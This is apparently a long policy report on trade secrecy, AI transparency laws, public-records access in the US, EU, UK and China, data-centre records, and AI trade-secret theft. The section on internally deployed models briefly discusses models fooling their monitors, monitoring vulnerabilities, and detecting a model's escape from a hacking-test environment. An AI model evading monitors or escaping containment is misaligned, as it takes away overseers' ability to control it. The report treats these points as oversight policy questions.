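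Bernal ruled only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, not that AB 2013 is constitutional. A company in xAI's position does have trouble proving its case, because it has to describe a secret to defend it, though courts can let parties file such evidence under seal. OpenAI and Anthropic posted their summaries without suing, and xAI has posted a general one, which makes it harder to argue that compliance destroys anything valuable.

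xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which heard the case on November 18. Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported that the judges appeared sceptical of xAI's argument and cited their court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. One of them, Danielle Forrest, also asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by November 28, and the law remains in force.

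### Should the public interest override a trade secret?

Hattingh argues in a 2025 article in Lawfare, a legal publication, that bills like SB 53 have the opposite fault and protect trade secrets too well. The way a company tests a model for danger can itself be a trade secret. Suppose a developer invents a cheap, effective safety test that a competitor could copy from the basic idea alone. The developer could lawfully redact the entire test, and readers could not judge whether the model was safe. Companies can also stretch the definition of a trade secret, because nobody checks their claims.

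Under his proposal, developers could no longer redact a trade secret if, without it, the public would not be reasonably informed about a model's catastrophic risks or how the developer manages them. They could still redact the same passage for another reason, such as public safety. Developers would also submit their redactions to the attorney general, who could challenge them after hearing the developer's side and any alternative wording it offered. Federal rules on hazardous chemicals and several states' rules on fracking already require companies to defend their trade secret claims.

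Hattingh thinks legislators should act early because of the takings cases. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court protected data the company submitted while the government was promising confidentiality, but not data it submitted after the promise ended. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a law that could have led to the publication of cigarette ingredients, because tobacco companies had long been allowed to keep them secret. If AI companies spend years under laws that always let them redact trade secrets, they may acquire a similar expectation of secrecy, and a state that later wanted more disclosure might have to compensate them.

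Developers have a fairly good reply. An override would be most useful for the information that costs most to develop, and competitors abroad would also read whatever was published. A company that expected to lose a safety technique on publication would have less reason to invest in one. It could also avoid the rule, because Hattingh would let developers decide what goes into their frameworks. A cautious lawyer would advise leaving the technique out, so that there was no redaction to challenge. The state could instead examine the full text in confidence. Hattingh himself, writing about AB 2013, accepts that disclosure to regulators might serve some of the public's interest.

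The two proposals don't depend on each other, and the review of redactions seems easier to defend. It would let someone outside the company check whether a redacted passage really was a trade secret, and a genuine secret would stay secret. The override would matter in the remaining cases, where the secret is real but the public needs it to assess a serious risk. Nobody knows how common those cases are, because only the companies see what they redact.

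### How much do companies disclose?

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose about building and selling their models, using 100 yes-or-no indicators. These cover the resources that go into a model (such as data, labour and computing power), the model itself and its testing, and its use and effects after release. The researchers asked each company to submit a report. For six companies, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, they had to gather the information themselves, searching public sources with some help from AI agents.

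The average score was 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 in the first edition in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney each scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one.

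The fall in scores since 2024 probably overstates how much less companies disclose, because Wan and colleagues rewrote many of the indicators and added companies that disclose little, such as xAI. But most of the companies they had scored before also did worse. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14. Some companies stopped publishing information they had previously disclosed, such as AI21 Labs, which had reported its training compute and energy use in 2024. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the scores also depend on how much effort a company puts into its report.

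Companies that release model weights were not consistently open in other respects. Among those that do, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are far more influential, averaged 30.

Companies were most secretive about training data, computing power, and how people use their models and with what effects. They said more about safety tests, but often too little for outsiders to repeat them, and no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests. Such overlap can inflate scores, as a leaked exam would. Wan and colleagues infer that companies disclose as much as they choose to, since market pressure does not push them all in the same direction, and do not expect disclosure on many of these topics to improve without new policy.

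The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index was finished before SB 53 and AB 2013 took effect, so it cannot show whether those laws work, but it does show what they leave out. AB 2013 requires a summary of training data. SB 53's transparency report covers safety assessments, which companies already disclosed more readily, but it does not require figures for computing power or for how people use a model.

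### Models that companies use only internally

SB 53 requires a transparency report only when a developer makes a model available to someone outside the company. A developer can therefore use a more powerful model internally for months and publish nothing specific about it. At least one of the models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased. The public framework must explain how the company manages risks from internal use, but only OES receives the periodic summaries, and the law does not specify their contents.

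Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose a list. They include any model that does important work inside the company, such as AI research, writing training code or evaluating other models, even if customers can use it too. Developers would disclose information in four areas:

- **Capabilities:** how the model is related to the company's public models, how it scores on tests of AI research and programming, and what share of the company's internal computing it uses.
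- **Use:** what tasks it does, whether it works without human direction for seconds or for days, and how many of the changes to the training process a human expert reviews.
- **Safeguards:** how the company monitors the model, and whether it has tried to get the model to fool its monitors.
- **Governance:** which uses the company forbids, who has access, and what it will do if the model behaves in a worrying way.

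The companies' objections differ from one area to the next. Disclosing a sudden rise in internal computing might reveal a new project and prompt competitors to speed up their own. A list of tasks could show rivals where AI saves the most work. Details about monitoring could help an attacker, or a model trying to avoid detection.

Charnock and colleagues would deal with most of this by publishing only general or delayed information and giving the rest to regulators or to outside experts bound by confidentiality. There is some evidence that publishing general figures does little damage. Anthropic, for example, has said publicly that staff using its Mythos Preview model reported an average fourfold productivity gain. Giving outsiders access to confidential details can also benefit the company. A METR researcher spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found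 several new vulnerabilities. Charnock and colleagues concede that their proposal cannot remove the risk that regulators will disapprove of what they learn.

The periodic summaries to OES already give California a confidential channel for this information. The legislature could require companies to answer specific questions in them, such as how they isolate models during hacking tests and how they would notice an escape. An official who had read OpenAI's answers before June 2026 might have asked about the one service that still connected the test environment to the internet.

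## How do Europe, Britain and China handle access to AI records?

The European Union can make AI developers hand over documents, source code and model weights, but it keeps most of this material confidential. Britain relies on developers to share information voluntarily. China makes companies register many AI services with the state, which publishes short lists of them. People in all three places can request government records, and the rules in each sometimes allow the public interest to outweigh a company's secrecy.

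### What a developer gives the EU's AI Office

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025). The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these companies, including US developers that release frontier models in Europe.

The developer must publish a summary of the model's training data. In the Commission's template, the developer lists the web domains it scraped most heavily, but not individual works. An illustrator could learn from the summary that the developer had scraped the site hosting her drawings, but not whether it had used the drawings.

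The developer must also keep technical documentation, which the public does not see, on how it designed, trained and tested the model. The Commission can request this documentation and anything else it needs to check compliance with the Act (Springlex, *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*, 2024). A developer that has signed the safety chapter of the Code of Practice also sends the AI Office a Model Report explaining why it considers the model's risks acceptable. The developer publishes at most a summary, and can leave out sensitive commercial information.

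Officials can also examine the model themselves. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August, lets them demand the weights, the source code and every level of access that the company's employees have. They can make the company switch off logging so that it cannot watch how they test its model.

Article 78 of the AI Act requires everyone who applies the Act, including outside experts, to protect trade secrets, source code, investigations and national security. It refers to exceptions in the EU's trade-secrets directive for people who reveal a secret while exercising their freedom of expression or to expose wrongdoing in the public interest. Those exceptions can protect a journalist or whistleblower from being sued, but they don't give anyone a right to obtain documents from the Commission.

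The July regulation adds rules for cases in which the Commission is considering a fine. The Commission can tell a company to justify each claim of secrecy, supply a redacted version and describe each passage it removed. This is similar to a Vaughn index, except that the company writes it. If the company does not comply, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. It can also disclose a genuine secret if it finds "an overriding interest in its disclosure", after giving the company a week to object. But these rules exist mainly to let an accused company see the evidence against it. Anyone else has to use the EU's general law on access to documents.

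### Requests for AI Act records

According to the European Commission, the EU's access law, Regulation 1049/2001, gives a right of access to EU citizens and to people and organisations based in a member state, whereas FOIA is open to anyone in the world. The Commission has 15 working days to answer and can take 15 more. An applicant who is refused can ask for a review, and then go to the EU's General Court or complain to the European Ombudsman.

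The Commission must refuse access if disclosure would harm public security, defence or international relations, and no public interest can override these exceptions. It must also refuse if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests or an investigation, "unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure". A general appeal to transparency seldom succeeds, because the courts expect applicants to identify a specific public interest. EU law presumes an overriding public interest in disclosing information about emissions into the environment, but it has no such presumption for AI. In 2019 the General Court relied on the emissions presumption when it annulled the European Food Safety Authority's refusal to release parts of company studies on the weedkiller glyphosate.

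According to the European Commission's *Application in 2025 of Regulation (EC) No 1049/2001* (2026), the Commission received 6,434 requests in 2025, about 360 of them to the department that contains the AI Office. Across all departments, it released 28.5% of the requested documents in full and 48.7% in part, and refused 22.8%. Commercial interests accounted for 13.9% of the exceptions it applied in first replies, compared with 54.6% for personal data. About two-thirds of the reviews that applicants requested led to more disclosure.

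Most of the published requests for AI Act records concern how officials wrote the rules. In December 2025 a researcher asked who had taken part in drafting the Code of Practice and what they had submitted. According to the correspondence on AsktheEU, a website where people file such requests, the Commission missed its extended deadline and then asked him to limit his request to 15 documents. It held 354 feedback forms on the first draft alone. He replied that no law sets a limit of 15, and offered to accept only the submissions on safety and security. The Commission later sent him 17 attachments in three batches. An easier request, recorded in AsktheEU's *AI Act presentation* (2025), produced slides that the AI Office had shown to members of the European Parliament.

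Another applicant wanted trade documents about the AI Act proposal, to find out whether the EU had put trade negotiations ahead of its own lawmaking. The Commission withheld four of them to protect international relations, and the European Ombudsman opened an inquiry in 2024. The Commission then released large parts of the documents. The Ombudsman accepted the remaining redactions, noting that EU institutions have wide discretion in applying the international relations exception.

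A dispute about the social network X is the closest guide to how the Commission might treat a developer's Model Report. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services, and X had published its assessment with parts removed. The Commission refused to release the full report, arguing that disclosure could undermine its investigation of X and harm the company commercially. It relied on a general presumption of non-disclosure, which lets an institution refuse a whole category of documents without examining each one. Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman confirms maladministration by Commission* reports that on May 7, 2026, in an inquiry opened in September 2024, the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found that the Commission should have assessed the report individually, including the parts X had removed. MLex's *Refusal of access to X risk report under EU digital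 law* (2026) notes that her findings are not binding.

The Commission would probably refuse a request for a full Model Report on similar grounds. Under Anjinho's approach, it would at least have to read the report and release the harmless parts. That could help a requester if the developer had cut more from its public summary than necessary. No EU court has settled this for AI Act records, and a judge might find that Article 78 justifies a general presumption against disclosure.

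Requesters also depend on what developers have to write down, because the AI Office can't release figures that developers never record. In February 2026 the Ombudsman opened an inquiry into a complaint by a member of the European Parliament about records of energy use. The AI Act requires developers to keep these records up to date, but the Code of Practice allegedly exempts them in some circumstances (Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies* (2026)).

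### Britain's public-interest test

Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 covers the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models and is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Officials have 20 working days to answer a request. They can withhold trade secrets and information whose release would harm someone's commercial interests (section 43), and information that must be kept secret to safeguard national security (section 24). Both exemptions are "qualified", so officials must still release the information unless the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure.

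In a commercial case, officials have to identify whose interests are at stake, how disclosure would harm them and how likely that harm is, and then weigh the public interest. The Upper Tribunal's *Ecotricity Group Limited v (1) The Information Commissioner* (2026), a case about pig culling, deals with each step. A requester who disagrees with the officials can complain to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), an independent regulator that can order disclosure. Either side can then appeal to a tribunal.

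Some exemptions are absolute. One covers information supplied by or relating to the intelligence agencies, including the signals agency GCHQ, so their part in testing a model would stay secret. Another covers information that an outside party gave in confidence, if releasing it would let that party sue for breach of confidence. A developer would probably rely on this exemption for its test results. Although the exemption is absolute, a court hearing such a suit would still consider whether the public interest justified the disclosure.

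Requests about the institute have mostly produced administrative details. DSIT's *Response* (2024) disclosed some of the information requested about an invitation-only safety conference in San Francisco, including its budget and how the institute chose guests. The department disclosed more in *FOI2024-00441* (2024) after the requester complained that some questions remained unanswered. It also partly answered a request about the declared interests of two people with government roles, one of them at the institute, who the requester said held shares in the AI company Faculty.

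The Act has been more useful for checking what the government's deals with developers achieve. The consultancy Valliance asked DSIT about its memorandum of understanding with OpenAI, which ministers had presented as a way to test AI in public services. Lagonsin (2026), in *UK OpenAI deal yields no trials after seven months*, reported that the department had run no trials under it. Disclosing this put no obvious OpenAI trade secret at risk.

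Authorities often refuse broad requests because answering them would cost too much. A central government department can refuse if finding the information would take more than 24 hours of work, valued at £600. DSIT used this limit to refuse a request for a minister's full ChatGPT history. A British public authority also cited cost when it refused a request for all its agreements with 14 named companies and organisations, including Anthropic. Officials would find it harder to refuse a request for one named agreement because of cost, but they could still claim that its terms were commercially sensitive.

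The institute's voluntary arrangements also limit which records people can request. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes the institute's work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary collaboration. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* covers a case in which a developer reportedly did not take part, which would leave the institute with no results from those tests to release. Officials could reasonably argue that publishing confidential results would lead more companies to decline testing, and the ICO would have to take that into account.

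### Why ARIA is outside the Act

The UK Parliament left the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, out of the Freedom of Information Act. The government modelled ARIA on the US military research agency DARPA and set it up with a budget of £800 million. It funds speculative science, including a £59 million programme on AI safeguards.

Ministers mainly argue that requests would distract a small staff. Science minister Lord Vallance told the House of Lords in July 2025 that ARIA had spent 300 hours in a few months on environmental requests alone, according to Parallel Parliament (2025), which republishes parliamentary debates. He added that the founders of DARPA's predecessor thought other countries had failed to copy it because they controlled their agencies too tightly. ARIA publishes its grants and spending, and auditors examine its accounts. During the 2021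 debates, a supporter of the exclusion said that UK Research and Innovation, a much larger funder, needed a team to handle its 300 or more requests a year (Parallel Parliament's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Bill (Sixth sitting) Debate* (2021)).

Critics answer that DARPA is subject to FOIA. Requests referring to DARPA averaged 47 a year from 2009 to 2019, according to figures given in Parliament and republished by Parallel Parliament. Vallance replied that DARPA has far more staff. The Campaign for Freedom of Information, quoted in Statewatch's *New research agency must not be exempt from freedom of information law*, called ARIA's exclusion "wholly unjustified" because the Act already protects commercial secrets and research. Labour supported an amendment to include ARIA while in opposition, but dropped the idea in government.

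Officials also tried to keep the evidence for the exclusion secret. In *Department for Business, Energy & Industrial Strategy* (2022), the ICO ordered the business department to release it, finding that the public interest favoured disclosure. In *Revealed* (2022), openDemocracy, the news organisation that won the case, quoted experts who thought the material showed how weak the government's argument was.

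ARIA still has to answer requests for environmental information, which come under separate regulations. In August 2024 two journalists used those regulations to ask about its climate-monitoring grants. ARIA replied twice that the information was not environmental, a position a former government FOI lawyer ridiculed in Prospect's *Uncovering the secrets of ARIA* (2025). ARIA gave way only after the ICO disagreed.

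ICO's *Decision notice* (2025) nevertheless let ARIA withhold technical details of two projects, at the University of St Andrews and Cranfield University, which had received about £856,000 between them. The ICO accepted that the public had an interest in how ARIA spent that money. But ARIA had disclosed the planned outputs of the other nine projects in full, and competitors could have used the withheld details to copy the researchers' work. The decision weakens the case for excluding ARIA from the main Act, because the environmental information regulations protected its researchers' secrets even though they presume disclosure. Information about ARIA's AI projects will rarely count as environmental, so the public usually has no similar way to request it.

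AI could increase the burden of information requests. In the 2025 debate, one peer warned that someone could use it to generate 100,000 questions in half an hour, and Vallance accepted that this was possible. Every public body would face this problem, so limits on cost and vexatious requests seem a better answer than excluding individual agencies.

### China's registers and secrecy rules

China has had national rules on requesting government information since 2008. A 2019 revision removed the requirement that applicants need the information for their work, daily life or research. Agencies have 20 working days to reply and can take 20 more. They must withhold state secrets and anything that could endanger national security, public security, the economy or social stability.

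The agency must also withhold business secrets whose release would harm a company, unless the company agrees to release them or the agency decides that withholding them would have a major effect on the public interest. On paper, the public interest exception resembles the European override. An applicant can ask for an administrative review or sue, but Chinese courts are not independent of the Communist Party, and the secrecy authorities decide whether disputed information is a state secret.

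China's revised state-secrets law took effect in May 2024. State secrets can include scientific and technological matters, and people who handle them need approval to travel abroad. The revision also requires agencies to protect "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could cause harm if leaked. An official who doesn't want to release an AI company's safety file therefore has several broad grounds for refusing.

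Chinese regulators publish some information that US regulators do not. Since 2022, companies have had to register recommendation algorithms that can influence public opinion, and the Cyberspace Administration of China posts lists naming each algorithm, its owner and its purpose. In 2024 it began publishing a similar list of generative AI services, which had 302 entries by the end of that year. Companies must also assess their own security, including how their models answer test questions on banned subjects. The regulators don't publish these assessments, so the public can learn from the lists that a service passed the state's review, but not how well it did.

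The state also limits what some researchers can reveal in person. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, fearing that they might disclose confidential information about China's progress or that the US might detain them. The Information reported soon afterwards that some DeepSeek employees had to hand their passports to the company's owner. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and neither shows how many people the restrictions affect. DeepSeek kept publishing its models and detailed technical papers, so the restrictions were not a general ban on sharing research.

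### When can the public interest outweigh a company's secret?

| | Does the law weigh the public interest against a business secret? | Who decides first? | Who can overrule them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (FOIA) | No, though agencies must usually foresee harm from disclosure | The agency | A federal judge |
| European Union | Yes, if the public interest is "overriding" | The Commission | The General Court; the Ombudsman can only recommend |
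| Britain | Yes, under section 43 | The public body | The ICO, then the tribunals; in rare cases a minister can veto disclosure |
| China | Yes, if secrecy would have a major effect on the public interest | The agency | A higher agency or a court, in principle |

Suppose a government holds a developer's confidential report on a failed safety test, and a journalist argues that the public needs to know about it. Under FOIA, a US judge could not order the report's release merely because the failure matters to the public. Hattingh's proposed override would change that only for what companies publish under state AI laws.

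In Brussels, the journalist could make the argument to the same Commission that had promised the developer confidentiality and might need its cooperation. The General Court can annul a refusal, and the Commission must then decide again. In China, the agency would also decide whether to release its own records, with much less outside scrutiny.

The journalist would have the best chance in Britain, where the ICO weighs the public interest itself and can order disclosure. But British officials are less likely than EU officials to have the report, because they cannot make a developer hand it over.

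## What do local public records reveal about AI data centres?

AI companies train and run their models in data centres, large buildings full of specialised chips. A company can keep its training methods private, but it has to deal with public bodies to build a data centre. It needs building permits from the city or county and usually an air-quality permit for its generators. It often buys water from a public utility and negotiates tax breaks with state or local officials. These bodies keep records, which people can request under state public-records laws unless an exemption applies.

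### What each kind of record shows

| Record | What it shows | What a rival or foreign service could infer | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air-quality permit | Number and size of backup generators, any gas turbines, often the owner and planned buildings | Peak power, and so roughly how many chips the site can hold | Plans change, and some sites have little backup power |
| Water records | Yearly use, sometimes future needs | How fast the site is growing; more detailed figures might indicate how it cools its servers | Reveals little about sites cooled mainly by air |
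| Power records | Planned connections and the electricity requested | When a site may open and how large it could become | Private utilities hold many of the contracts |
| Tax agreements | Length and terms of the tax break | Investment plans, and what terms to ask for | Companies ask officials to redact details |

Air permits are especially useful to outsiders. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research group tracks large AI data centres, notes that backup generators usually burn diesel, so developers have to tell regulators the number and power of the generators they plan to install. If the generators can run the whole site, their combined capacity is close to its peak demand. Permit applications may also contain blueprints.

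Tax records show how much data centre tax breaks cost the public. Reporters obtained Ohio's contracts with Amazon, Meta and Google. The contracts give Amazon tax breaks on any facility it builds in the state until at least 2055, Meta until 2056 and Google until 2058, according to WVXU's *Tax break debate stalls new Ohio data center laws. What now?* (2026). Henry's *Lame duck data center legislation?* (2026) reports that the sales-tax exemption cost Ohio almost $1.57 billion last year, nearly 12 times what officials first expected. Mint's *States that gave data centres billions in tax breaks* reports that voters were outraged when a news outlet revealed the scale of the exemption. The governor paused new applications in May, according to the same article, but the existing contracts still stand.

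Water records are sometimes reassuring because they show that data centres use a small share of the local supply. News 5 Cleveland's *How much water do data centers really use?* found that Google's data centre in New Albany, Ohio, used more than a billion gallons in 2025, more than a nearby suburb of about 13,000 people. But data centres accounted for only about 3% of the water that the Columbus utility supplied. In Oregon, the City of Hillsboro (2026) put data centres' share of its water at 1.76%, in answers it compiled from seven records requests.

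### Google's water use in The Dalles

Google opened a data centre in The Dalles, a small city in a dry part of Oregon, in 2006. In September 2021, while planning to expand there, it forbade city officials to disclose how much water the new buildings would need (Parks (2021), in *Residents seek more transparency from Google in water deal with The Dalles*). Mike Rogoway, a reporter for *The Oregonian*, emailed the public works director to ask how much water Google was already using. The city treated his question as a records request and refused it, saying the figure was a trade secret.

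The county's district attorney found that the city had not proved this and ordered it to release the figure. The city instead sued Rogoway and his newspaper. Google provided more than $100,000 for the lawsuit, according to *We Now Know How Much Water Google’s Oregon Data Centers Use* (Moss, 2022). The mayor said Google was worried that competitors would learn how it cooled its servers. A yearly total reveals little about a cooling system, though a competitor that also knew the site's power consumption could estimate how efficiently Google used water.

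Google eventually changed its mind, and the city settled in December 2022. Under the agreement attached to Wasco County Circuit Court's *Stipulated General Judgment of Dismissal* (2022), the city released Google's total water use for each year from 2012 to 2021 and promised to release later totals on request. The city also paid $53,173 towards the newspaper's legal costs. Neither side admitted fault, and the city can still claim that other records, such as individual meter readings, are trade secrets. No court decided whether a data centre's water use can be a trade secret.

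The figures below come from Moss, WaterWatch's *Google’s Water Use Soaring in the Dalles, Records Show*, OPB (2026), OPB's *As Google’s water demands grow, The Dalles aims to pull more* (2026) and OregonLive's *More Oregon water for Google’s data centers, more concern over secrecy* (2026).

| Year | Google's water use (million gallons) | Share of the city's water |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 104 | 12% |
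| 2019 | 233 | – |
| 2020 | 280 | – |
| 2021 | 355 | 29% |
| 2024 | 434 | About a third |
| 2025 | Nearly 550 | Nearly 40% |

After the settlement, Google told the Associated Press that it would stop treating site-level water use as a trade secret anywhere in the country, according to *Google uses a lot of water in Oregon’s city of The Dalles* by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. Google has continued to expand in The Dalles, which makes it hard to believe that the yearly totals were a valuable secret.

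Rogoway told Columbia Journalism Review's *‘The Largest Hay Shed in Oregon’?* (2026) that he still can't get Google's forecasts of its future water use. Those forecasts matter because the city wants federal land to enlarge its reservoir. Officials say the project is for a growing population and that they would have planned it without Google. The population has grown by 12% since 2012, while Google's water use more than quadrupled between 2012 and 2024. These figures don't prove the officials wrong, but residents now have some evidence to question them with.

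The city's past secrecy still comes up in debates about Google. Dave Anderson, the former public works director, said in WaterWatch's *Trust Issues Rise to the Surface in The Dalles Water Dispute* that officials had tried to be open about everything except the quantity of water. He said that bringing up the old secrecy now raises public concern and leaves room for false claims. Google says in *Building the right way* that it has spent $28 million on local water and sewer infrastructure, including an underground storage system that it gave to the city.

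### Nondisclosure agreements with local governments

Developers often ask officials to sign nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) before discussing a project with them. University of Mary Washington researchers found NDAs in 25 of the 31 Virginia localities with an existing, approved or proposed data centre, according to Tom's Guide's *States are starting to ban the secrecy behind AI data centers*. WPR reported NDAs in four of seven major projects in Wisconsin. WLRN's *NDAs are hiding data center deals, drawing ire from locals* (2026) reports that Louisiana elected officials had signed at least 54 NDAs since early 2024, though some concerned projects other than data centres. These counts cover only places that people chose to investigate, so they don't give a national rate.

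Reporters found the Louisiana agreements through public-records requests, so an NDA doesn't necessarily prevent the public from getting records. But people can't request records about a project they have never heard of, and developers often use code names and shell companies. In FOX 9's *'It was really a breach of trust'*, Minnesota county commissioner Annie Harala said she regretted signing an NDA without knowing that the project was Google's.

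Developers have some good reasons to keep projects secret at first. Landowners may raise their prices if they learn that a large technology company wants to buy, as the Minnesota Chamber of Commerce argued in FOX 9's *Minnesota data centers*. Developers may also want to protect engineering designs and the names of possible tenants. But Uptime Institute's *Community backlash forces operators to rethink NDA use* (2026) notes that secrecy also lets developers play one location off against another, which can cost the public money.

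The concern about land prices mostly disappears once a developer has secured its site, which fits well with a rule in Pima County, Arizona. According to the AI Now Institute, all NDAs there expire 90 days before a public body votes on a project, and the project's details must then become public.

Several states considered broader restrictions in 2026. On August 18, Pennsylvania's governor barred agencies under his authority from signing NDAs with data centre developers. Spotlight PA (2026) reported that month that a bill to prohibit or discourage such agreements had passed the state House but not the Senate. In March, a Minnesota House committee approved a ban on local governments signing NDAs.

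A new Ohio law that took effect on March 20 made confidential any information that companies gave local governments in connection with economic development assistance. Officials who disclosed it could face criminal charges, according to FBT Gibbons' *Ohio HB 479 to Narrow Confidentiality Rules for Economic Development Assistance*. The Franklin County Auditor's *Ohio Law Muddling Transparency Must Be Fixed* (2026) argued that the rule could hide basic facts about public decisions. Legislators soon narrowed the confidentiality rule to individual pay and payroll information, effective September 23 (CCAO's *House Bill 479* (2026)).

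Another Ohio bill, which had not passed by mid-November, would only state that NDAs don't override public-records law. Its supporter Brian Chavez acknowledged in WCPO's *Ohio lawmakers take up sweeping data center regulations bill* that the bill would not change what people are entitled to see. In November, voters in all 18 Ohio communities with data centre measures on the ballot chose to restrict or ban development.

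Microsoft promised in March to stop using NDAs with local governments. Amazon followed in October and OpenAI in November, although OpenAI kept narrow protections for confidential business information. Saxena (2026), in *Nondisclosure Agreements Are Routine. Why Are They Controversial for Data Centers?*, points out that such pledges don't always cover partners and contractors. An OpenAI project in Wisconsin still relies on two confidentiality agreements that its partners signed with a state agency.

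### How Epoch AI estimates a site's computing power

Epoch AI finds data centres through news reports, company announcements and satellite images, then searches for permits. In the images, its researchers look for rows of backup generators, an electrical substation and cooling equipment outside the buildings. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the size of the cooling system indicates how much computing equipment a building can support.

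One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch AI's model estimates a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW) from these measurements. A permit gives the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI compared six sources, including company statements and its own models. They put the total power capacity of each building between 139 and 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. Its default assumptions then allow a rough calculation:

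1. Dividing 147 MW by 1.4, to allow for cooling and other overheads, leaves about 105 MW for computing equipment.
2. If each chip draws 1.2 kilowatts, and the rest of the computing equipment raises that by a factor of 1.74, the building can hold about 50,000 chips.
3. At $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, the building and its contents would cost about $4 billion.

Epoch AI says its estimates of computing power capacity fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. If it estimates 100 MW, the true value would therefore usually be between 71 and 140 MW. When Epoch AI compared its cooling model with other evidence, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of the reference values. However, it had adjusted the model using some of the same evidence, so this test probably makes the model look more accurate than it is.

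Misidentifying equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated an implausible 1.5 gigawatts. Some Amazon buildings have no obvious cooling equipment outside, so the model doesn't work for them. As of December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

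### Do these records help spies and saboteurs?

A saboteur could use a permit to find out how much backup power a site has, and blueprints might show where the most vulnerable equipment is. A foreign intelligence service could combine permits from many sites to estimate how much computing power US companies will have in two or three years. Rivals could do the same and adjust their own plans.

But much of this is visible in satellite images. Epoch AI can buy images sharp enough to count the fans on a cooling unit, and a foreign state can do at least as well. Rivals can also pay for the analysis. Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that the firm SemiAnalysis sells companies a model based partly on such images. Withholding a finished site's size or location would therefore do little to keep that information from a capable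 adversary, but it would make it harder for residents and local reporters to find.

The security argument for secrecy is stronger for information that satellites can't see, such as floor plans, wiring and security systems. Residents rarely need these details to judge a project, and officials can redact them while releasing totals for water, power and tax breaks.

Whether to disclose a data centre's planned capacity is a harder question, because residents can use the figure to estimate how much water and electricity their town may have to supply, and competitors can use it to estimate how much computing power is coming. But competitors may not learn who will use that computing power, since AI companies rent much of their capacity and often keep those deals secret. The town may have to build pipes or enlarge a reservoir years before the site is finished, so its residents have a good claim to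 see the forecast before officials approve the project.

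## How are AI companies' secrets stolen?

In the best-documented theft of AI secrets, a Google engineer copied plans for the company's AI supercomputers to his personal cloud account. Google had given him access to the files for his job. AI companies have also lost information through hackers, careless contractors and customers using false identities. They also accuse rivals of taking secrets by hiring away their staff.

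### Linwei Ding and Google's supercomputers

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's AI chips, the network cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together to train a model. They would help someone build a better training system, but they did not include a model's weights.

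Around June 2022 Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, Rongshu. The next year he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan, and told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He didn't tell Google about either company. Prosecutors said that while Ding was promoting Zhisuan in China, an intern used Ding's Google badge several times to make it look as though Ding was in the office (Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*).

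The March 2024 indictment describes how Ding avoided detection. He pasted text from Google's files into the notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded the PDFs. In December 2023 Google noticed a later upload from China and questioned him. He said he had only wanted a record of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted the material. After he resigned, Google learned that he had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor event in Beijing. It then checked his network history and found the earlier uploads, the first of which he had made more than a year and a half before.

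In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts, seven of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. For espionage, prosecutors had to prove that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. His lawyer told the jury that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). The Wire China reported that prosecutors offered no evidence that he had forwarded the alleged secrets to anyone.

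Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage convictions on August 20 but upheld the theft convictions (Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026)). He found too little evidence that Ding, while copying the files, meant to help the Chinese government or knew that he would. Ding applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai only in late 2023, after the copying had ended. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

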